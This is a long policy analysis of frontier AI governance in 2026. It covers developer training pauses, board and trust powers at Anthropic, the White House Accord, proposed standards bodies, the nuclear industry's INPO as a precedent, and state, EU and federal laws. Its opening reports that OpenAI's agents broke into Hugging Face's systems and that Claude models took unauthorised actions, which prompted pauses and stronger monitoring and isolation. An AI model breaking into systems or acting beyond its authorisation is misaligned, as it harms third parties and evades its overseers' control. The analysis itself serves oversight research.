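OpenAI was the first to pause, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. This included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused work in some training environments after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. The pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*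 (2026). In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

Incidents explain most of this. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers faces possible lawsuits, official investigations and nervous customers. For a while, it might lose more by carrying on as before than it would lose to competitors by stopping for two weeks. If this explanation is right, the restraint should fade as attention does, but too little time has passed to know whether it will.

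Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is harder to explain this way. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei called the resulting delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. However, smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time.

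Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The price should have fallen if investors had seen the delay as a pure loss, so the rise is some evidence that a check can pay for itself. The evidence is weak because the share price was already volatile. The company's valuation had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Investors may also have been reacting to other parts of the same essay, such as Amodei's proposals for legislation, or to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption.

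Outside pressure was also strong. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. This pressure harms the company itself, which recruits partly on its reputation for care.

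Anthropic may also expect a law. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for federal legislation and presents the company's own measures as first steps towards following them voluntarily. A developer that expects regulation loses less by complying early, and it can influence what the rules require. Developers may also want rules for other reasons, such as burdening smaller competitors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

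Competition still seems to limit what Anthropic will do alone. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed. The company might lengthen it if the trial goes well.

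In an essay published the same day, OpenAI similarly said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. A company cannot reward a rival for keeping its checks if it does not know whether the rival has kept them.

### Whether good practices spread

Amodei has a theory of why checks can benefit a company, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to mention it to the companies they turned down. According to him, once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. In the game, this is the benefit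 of 3, which grows if rivals compete for the same scarce researchers.

The best evidence for the theory is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of its first version, and that some companies also introduced filters against biological weapons. But many of the later frameworks followed promises that companies had made to governments at Seoul, so official pressure was partly responsible. Outside evaluators are a more recent example. In September, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and it has since begun working with some. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month. The White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. But a pledge is easier to match than a pause, and an evaluator can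 report a problem without being able to stop a release.

Mowshowitz is sceptical of the theory, although he likes the recruiting effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he suggested that candidates might praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build more powerful models itself. If even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, as he believes, a company that spreads them while speeding up the competition may do more harm than good.

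### Who decided to pause

The 2026 pauses show that developers sometimes restrain themselves, but a governance check exists so that someone else can restrain the chief executive. Neither Nolan nor Scripps News reports that Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust demanded the November delay, which Amodei announced as a decision of the company. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay. In April, the company had added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it (version notes in Anthropic, 2026). Directors and trustees might have influenced Amodei in private. On the public evidence, though, the chief executive chose caution, and he or a successor would be equally free to choose otherwise.

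The evidence also includes only four pauses at two companies, all within about four months of a year with several alarming incidents, so it cannot show what developers will do once those incidents get less attention. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns policies, such as a pledge to pause or a published threshold, which are easier to rewrite than a board's powers.

The evidence on board powers is thinner and points in a different direction. Under version 3.0, the board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. If the same rule applied to the rewrite, the people whose job is to check Anthropic's executives accepted the end of the pause pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one board member publicly defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Independent people may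 find the competitive argument convincing, so a law requiring Anthropic to have such a board might have changed nothing in February 2026.

Meanwhile, the Trust's formal powers have grown. Version 3.2, from April 2026, authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Since version 3.0, both the board and the Trust have had to explicitly approve any risk report whose case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. A check is sensible here because competition makes this argument the most tempting.

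For ordinary risk reports, version 3.0 left the final decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. The two inform the board and the Trust afterwards. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would add relatively little burden, but Anthropic did not include it.

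## Can the developers bind themselves by agreement instead?

Rivals who would each drop a burdensome check can also promise one another to keep it. In the two-company game, this would leave both better off if each could see whether the other was keeping the promise and would lose something by breaking it. Six companies signed a broad agreement of this sort at the White House in September 2026, and three of them are planning a body to set common standards.

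### The White House Accord, layer by layer

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is dated 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All the leading American developers have therefore signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, though both companies train their own models.

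The Accord calls for four layers of controls and audits. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways, but it does not specify a result that would require a company to stop.

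The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the problems it finds get fixed. This resembles the internal audit unit that Schuett recommended, and most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had no equivalent. Unlike Schuett's recommendation, the Accord's description would allow the team to report to the executive whose controls it tests.

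The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the document doesn't specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which methods it uses, what it must report or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

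These gaps already matter. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and it is unsettled who will fund them and how much access they will get, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with external assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on staff who feel free to talk to them, and the Accord has no rule protecting those staff.

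The fourth layer is an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. This is the Accord's only structural element, and its weakest part is the committee's powers. Mondaq notes that the text sets no rules for the committee's work or for how it must respond to a serious finding. A committee that could only write to the chief executive would satisfy the wording about as well as one that could block a release.

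Some signatories had most of this already. OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, it is a committee of the nonprofit's board and can halt a model's release. Its chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board but was only an observer on the operating company's board, which gave the committee a little distance from the business. Anthropic's safety policy gives comparable work to its full board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The other signatories are listed companies, which must already have an audit committee of independent directors, and the Accord does not stop them from giving it the new job. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder would still have enough votes to decide who sits on it.

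The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* concluded that the Accord's commitments do not go much further than developers' earlier promises. That seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both pledged to bring in outside evaluators. For xAI and Meta, whose frameworks included little on governance, the commitments go beyond what they had put in writing.

### Dates without penalties

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, no penalty and no agency to supervise compliance. It leaves the question of legislation open: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A signatory could still face legal action, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its own practices. A developer that announced an audit and never held one would run some risk, but one that held a weak audit would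 run very little, because there is no standard it could have falsely claimed to meet.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set the first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

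The meeting made progress by turning a page of general language into steps that outsiders can check. But the auditor starts a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first it may have little to audit against. The committee's meeting is an aim, whereas the White House described the companies as having agreed or committed to the other steps. A committee that reviews compliance with the Accord may also find that the company has hired its auditor and formed its team, without ever discussing whether a particular model is safe to release.

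No signatory has missed a deadline yet, so nobody knows how the administration would respond if one did. The task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report should therefore arrive around the beginning of February, just after the last of the deadlines, and would be a natural place to name a company that had done nothing.

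Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed another agreement in Paris on 9 November. They committed to reporting known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, which is more openness than the Accord requires. The French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

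### A standards body without a government

A standards body could fill most of the gaps in the Accord, such as who counts as an auditor and what an audit covers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes a body under federal oversight that would write tests for dangerous capabilities and run them with government agencies and the national laboratories. Benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier models. Their developers would share new models 30 days before release, and the body would encourage them to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin,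 2026) adds that the body was meant to be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It depends on federal law, though people often cite it as successful self-regulation. The law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. Hassabis's proposal had equivalents for most of this, including federal oversight and, eventually, a compulsory test.

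Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work publicly on 15 September. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

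*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, gives more detail. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does to some extent. They expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round of assessments. The draft order had stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Both men signed the Accord, which no regulator enforces, within a week of the report.

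Accreditation would be a substantial improvement on the Accord, because a company could no longer call any friendly consultant an independent auditor. But the planned body resembles FINRA without the legal backing. A developer that disliked its decision could leave and keep selling models, and one that never joined would lose nothing except perhaps some reputation.

Antitrust law limits what such a body could do about the most burdensome checks. Competitors may generally share technical information about threats, but an agreement on how fast to develop products or when to release them looks much like a cartel restricting output. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. The Center for AI Safety suggested that the Accord's line on regular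 meetings between the companies may be its most important, if it works as such a waiver in practice.

Antitrust officials have not been encouraging. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. The department also has a procedure for reviewing proposed collaborations in advance. Agreements are therefore legally safest when the checks cost little, such as common audit methods, and riskiest when a check would make every developer delay a profitable model. A statute that imposed the delay would avoid this antitrust risk.

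### Rewarding developers for certification

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, proposed a way to make joining worthwhile. Under his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government would license private organisations to certify developers, and each developer could choose whether to seek certification and from which organisation. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

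In the game's terms, the protection is a private benefit that might exceed the cost of the check. Competition between certifiers should keep them technically up to date, since developers could leave one whose tests were slow or pointless. But developers could also leave a certifier because its tests were too hard, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks shopped around for the best rating on their mortgage securities. Ball's safeguard is that the government could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, and the developers that relied on that certifier would lose their protection.

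Whether this would work depends on how much developers fear the lawsuits. If courts rarely held them responsible for what customers do, the protection would be worth little, and cautious developers would pay for certification while reckless ones went without it. If the fear is strong, the protection would remove a pressure that was already making developers careful, and leave people harmed by certified models to bear their own losses. Ball's scheme also needs a statute, because companies cannot grant themselves immunity by agreement. Crowell & Moring reported that California laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, which is a step towards part of this scheme.

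### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

The Accord has a direct precedent in the eight commitments that seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders try to make the companies' models misbehave before release, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. None of them required a board committee.

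The promises covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could have kept releasing models for some time without the promises covering any of them. The second group's text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the company's own best. Under both texts, the promises were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

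Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and judged each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

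These scores probably understate what companies did, especially on security, because a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. They also do not measure what the promises changed. OpenAI might have scored nearly as well without promising anything, since outside testing and published reports on models were already becoming normal there in early 2023. Still, two years after a well-publicised promise to a president, outsiders could confirm only about half of it, and companies with low scores suffered no visible consequence. The Accord's audits could fix the lack of outside confirmation if the companies published them, which the Accord does not require.

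### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The best example of successful self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, and it spends about two weeks watching operators work, interviewing them and examining maintenance. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO presented plants' results to a room full of chief executives, so that the head of a badly run utility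 had to face his peers.

Financial pressure added to the embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. If an accident at one plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance, the federal Price-Anderson Act also requires the operators of every reactor to contribute, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor. A careful utility in Georgia may therefore have to pay for an accident at a careless one in Ohio, which gives it a strong reason to support tough inspections.

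INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants and can close them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years over poor management, with little result. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988. A private body had helped to remove a chief executive, but only after the government had closed the plant.

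Safety improved greatly in INPO's first decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at the typical reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. The Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO's share of the improvement is hard to estimate. Inspections by both INPO and the Commission also missed a serious defect at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

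The chemical industry tried something similar without the penalties. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, American manufacturers adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members were not improving their environmental performance any faster than other chemical companies, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

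| What INPO had | White House Accord | Planned standards body | Ball's certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operator as a member | Six companies, without Microsoft or Amazon | Three founders, with Meta expected to be outside the first round | Only developers that opt in |
| Inspectors from rival companies | An auditor chosen by the company | Accredited auditors, possibly its own tests | A private certifier chosen by the developer |
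| Money that depends on the result | None | None announced | Protection from some lawsuits |
| A regulator able to stop operations | None | None | The government licenses the certifiers but not the developers |

Some of the missing features would be harder to add than others. Peer inspection suited utilities because most were regional monopolies at the time, so an engineer who visited another company's plant learned nothing that would take away its customers. Google would be much more reluctant to let OpenAI's engineers watch a training run. Independent evaluators can fill some of that role, though few have had to run a frontier laboratory.

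Shared liability would not require developers to exchange secrets, and a serious accident at one developer would damage the others in any case. Insurers could demand a good audit before covering a developer, even without a statute. But a developer worth a trillion dollars can decline the policy and carry the risk itself. Nuclear operators cannot, because federal law requires them to hold insurance and to share the cost of one another's accidents, so even the financial half of the nuclear industry's self-regulation depended on Congress.

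## What do AI laws and bills already require inside a developer?

Congress has not set insurance and liability rules for AI developers like those that support the nuclear industry's inspections. Three states and the European Union have rules for frontier developers, and several federal proposals would go further. Most of these require a developer to document how it manages severe risks, follow what it wrote, and let outsiders check. No American AI law or bill discussed here appears to require a board committee, or to give anyone inside the company the power to stop a release that the chief executive wants. The EU's code of practice comes closest to such requirements.

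The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. OpenAI had published its own plan for a federal law in June, and Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines that plan provision by provision. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

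| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Internal governance | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework must describe governance practices; staff reports reach directors | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
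| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Both enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar developers | Published framework | State authorities | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it has been enforceable since August 2026 | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Oversight body, separate risk executive, internal audit | European AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
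| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; in committee in the House | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Published framework must cover governance practices | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed; not introduced | The largest developers | Safety plans; no board duty reported | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge can halt a model |
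| OpenAI's framework | Company proposal | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit covers governance structures | Auditors and a federal testing centre | Liability for severe harm |
| ARI's blueprint | Advocacy proposal | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Named officer; framework must include conditions for stopping | Federal examiners | Penalties and emergency halts |

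### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights, among other topics, including the internal governance practices that make sure the company follows the framework. The law leaves the content of those practices to the company, so a framework could have the chief executive personally approve every release or give that decision to a committee of outsiders.

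Once the company has published its framework, it must comply with it. The founder with 80% of the votes in the earlier example therefore can't lawfully ignore the framework, but he can still change it. SB 53 gives a company that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so he could amend the rule, release the model and publish both afterwards.

SB 53 helps boards most through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must run a channel for staff who work on catastrophic risk to report dangers anonymously, and must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. Directors therefore get some information that the chief executive has not filtered, but the law doesn't require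 them to act on it.

New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious incident. Kodama and Chen considered the two laws otherwise so similar that they did not discuss the RAISE Act separately. The RAISE Act assigns enforcement work to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience of judging companies' internal controls. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act groups the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related state laws.

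Two other California laws from autumn 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors of AI developers. SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of the certification scheme that Dean Ball proposed, and AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state. The laws' process for validating auditors could make audits more credible, but auditors still have no vote on whether a developer releases a model.

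Politics may explain why the state laws include so little about decision-making. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. A law that copied the companies' own frameworks would also copy the frameworks' weakness on governance. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to put named senior staff in charge of their safety protocols, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 for other reasons.

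### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning society-wide harms. Its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter's eighth commitment covers who inside the company is responsible for these risks.

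Under the eighth commitment, signatories define four responsibilities and assign them across the organisation. The Code presumes a company has done this properly if it adopts the following arrangement, as appropriate to the risks of its models.

- A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. One or more suitable independent bodies can do this instead.
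- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also be responsible for research or products.
- A head of internal audit or someone equivalent, with a supporting audit function, gives assurance that the system works.

This is nearly the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommended, with a board committee on top. Unlike the American state laws, it requires that certain jobs exist and that different people hold two of them. The Code's provisions on internal audit and a separate risk executive went beyond what most developers had put in writing.

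According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the same commitment also requires signatories to give risk staff enough people, money, information and computing power, allow open challenge to decisions about risk, and set incentives that don't reward staff for underestimating risk.

The Code does not give the committee a vote on releases, though. Another commitment requires signatories to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead, and not to proceed if they aren't. The company writes the criteria, and the Code does not require the committee to apply them, so an executive could make the judgement and tell the committee later.

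The Code is also optional. Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must show the European AI Office by other adequate means that they comply with the AI Act, and they can expect more requests for information. The Act itself does not mention risk committees or internal audit, so Meta could try to satisfy the Office with good testing and security and leave its board as it is. xAI signed the safety chapter, so it has agreed to have an oversight body, but Elon Musk can decide who sits on SpaceX's board.

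The sanctions are much larger than California's. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will examine how committees work in practice or only check that they exist.

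### Size tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Affiliates count towards the totals, so xAI's revenue would include SpaceX's rocket revenue. All five leading developers would almost certainly be in the top tier.

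A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to be placed above the bottom tier, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on research but earned $40 million, because it kept its best models for its own use, would be in the bottom tier. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on any model it released, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a verifier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

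### What the FRONTIER Act requires on governance

Large and very large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. Section 4 lists nine activities the framework must cover, including reviewing test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and "implementing internal governance practices to ensure implementation of such framework". The bill does not specify who reviews the results or who decides.

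An outside auditor must check every year whether the company has followed its framework. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. This implies that the company has put senior people in charge and given them authority, but the bill doesn't require it to. The wording closely follows SB 1047, which did require this. The word "empowerment" is the closest the bill comes to a structural requirement, because an auditor could report that the head of safety lacks authority.

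The bill doesn't mention directors, boards or board committees. It does require large developers to register with the Commerce Department and disclose certain owners. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded company lists only those with an interest of 50% or more. The bill doesn't define "interest". If the word refers to shares and not votes, Meta's filing could leave out Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the company's votes but owns less than a fifth of its shares.

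Structural rules could still enter the system in two ways. The first is regulation. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every topic on the section 4 list, including governance practices. An official might try to use these requirements to mandate an independent committee. A company would probably sue, and *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) would be a good precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule restricting unequal voting shares because Congress had not clearly given the agency power over how shareholders divide control. A rule requiring a committee that only monitors the framework would be easier to defend than one giving the committee a veto.

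Second, Section 5 requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the verifier assesses whether the company's framework, "governance policies and practices", monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The verifier can recommend changes, which could include creating a committee able to block releases.

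The company would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier's opinion on whether the response was adequate would then go to the Under Secretary. The bill's list of failures that can lead to a fine includes denying the verifier access but not rejecting a recommendation. However, the Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so some recommendations might become compulsory.

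The bill tries to stop verifiers from becoming lenient, which was the weakness in Ball's scheme. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved has inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, or at least to recommend many fixes. The developer still chooses which licensed verifier to hire.

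### A worrying test result under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the bill were law and the same founder, as chief executive of a very large developer, wanted to release a model after a worrying test. If his framework prohibited the release, he could amend it and publish his reasons within 30 days, provided that the new version still met the federal minimum. The verifier, which has access to the company's staff and records, might conclude that its last favourable assessment no longer held. It would then have seven days to send a supplemental report to him and the Under Secretary, and he would have seven more to reply. The model could be on sale before his reply was due.

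If the verifier judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model at once with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by renewable 90-day orders. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

An official in Washington could therefore stop the founder, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The founder would still decide if the danger were serious but not imminent, or if the company's own experts thought the model needed another two months of work. This is the strongest argument for adding an internal check to the bill, because a committee inside the company could act before release and on weaker evidence than a government needs.

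The bill would also be slow to take effect. If it became law in July 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due around the end of that year. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the first licence, probably in 2029.

If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September it was still awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

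Trahan is rewriting the bill, and may go ahead without Obernolte now that Democrats have won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November. Neither source mentions a change to the governance clauses.

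### Rival proposals

The other federal proposals differ mainly on which outsider should be able to stop a model, and how easily. OpenAI's framework would make developers submit models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. But the Center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. Khan pointed out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the Center's staffing. The yearly audits OpenAI proposes would cover "governance structures", but they would test whether a company had followed its own framework, which Khan noted the company would write itself.

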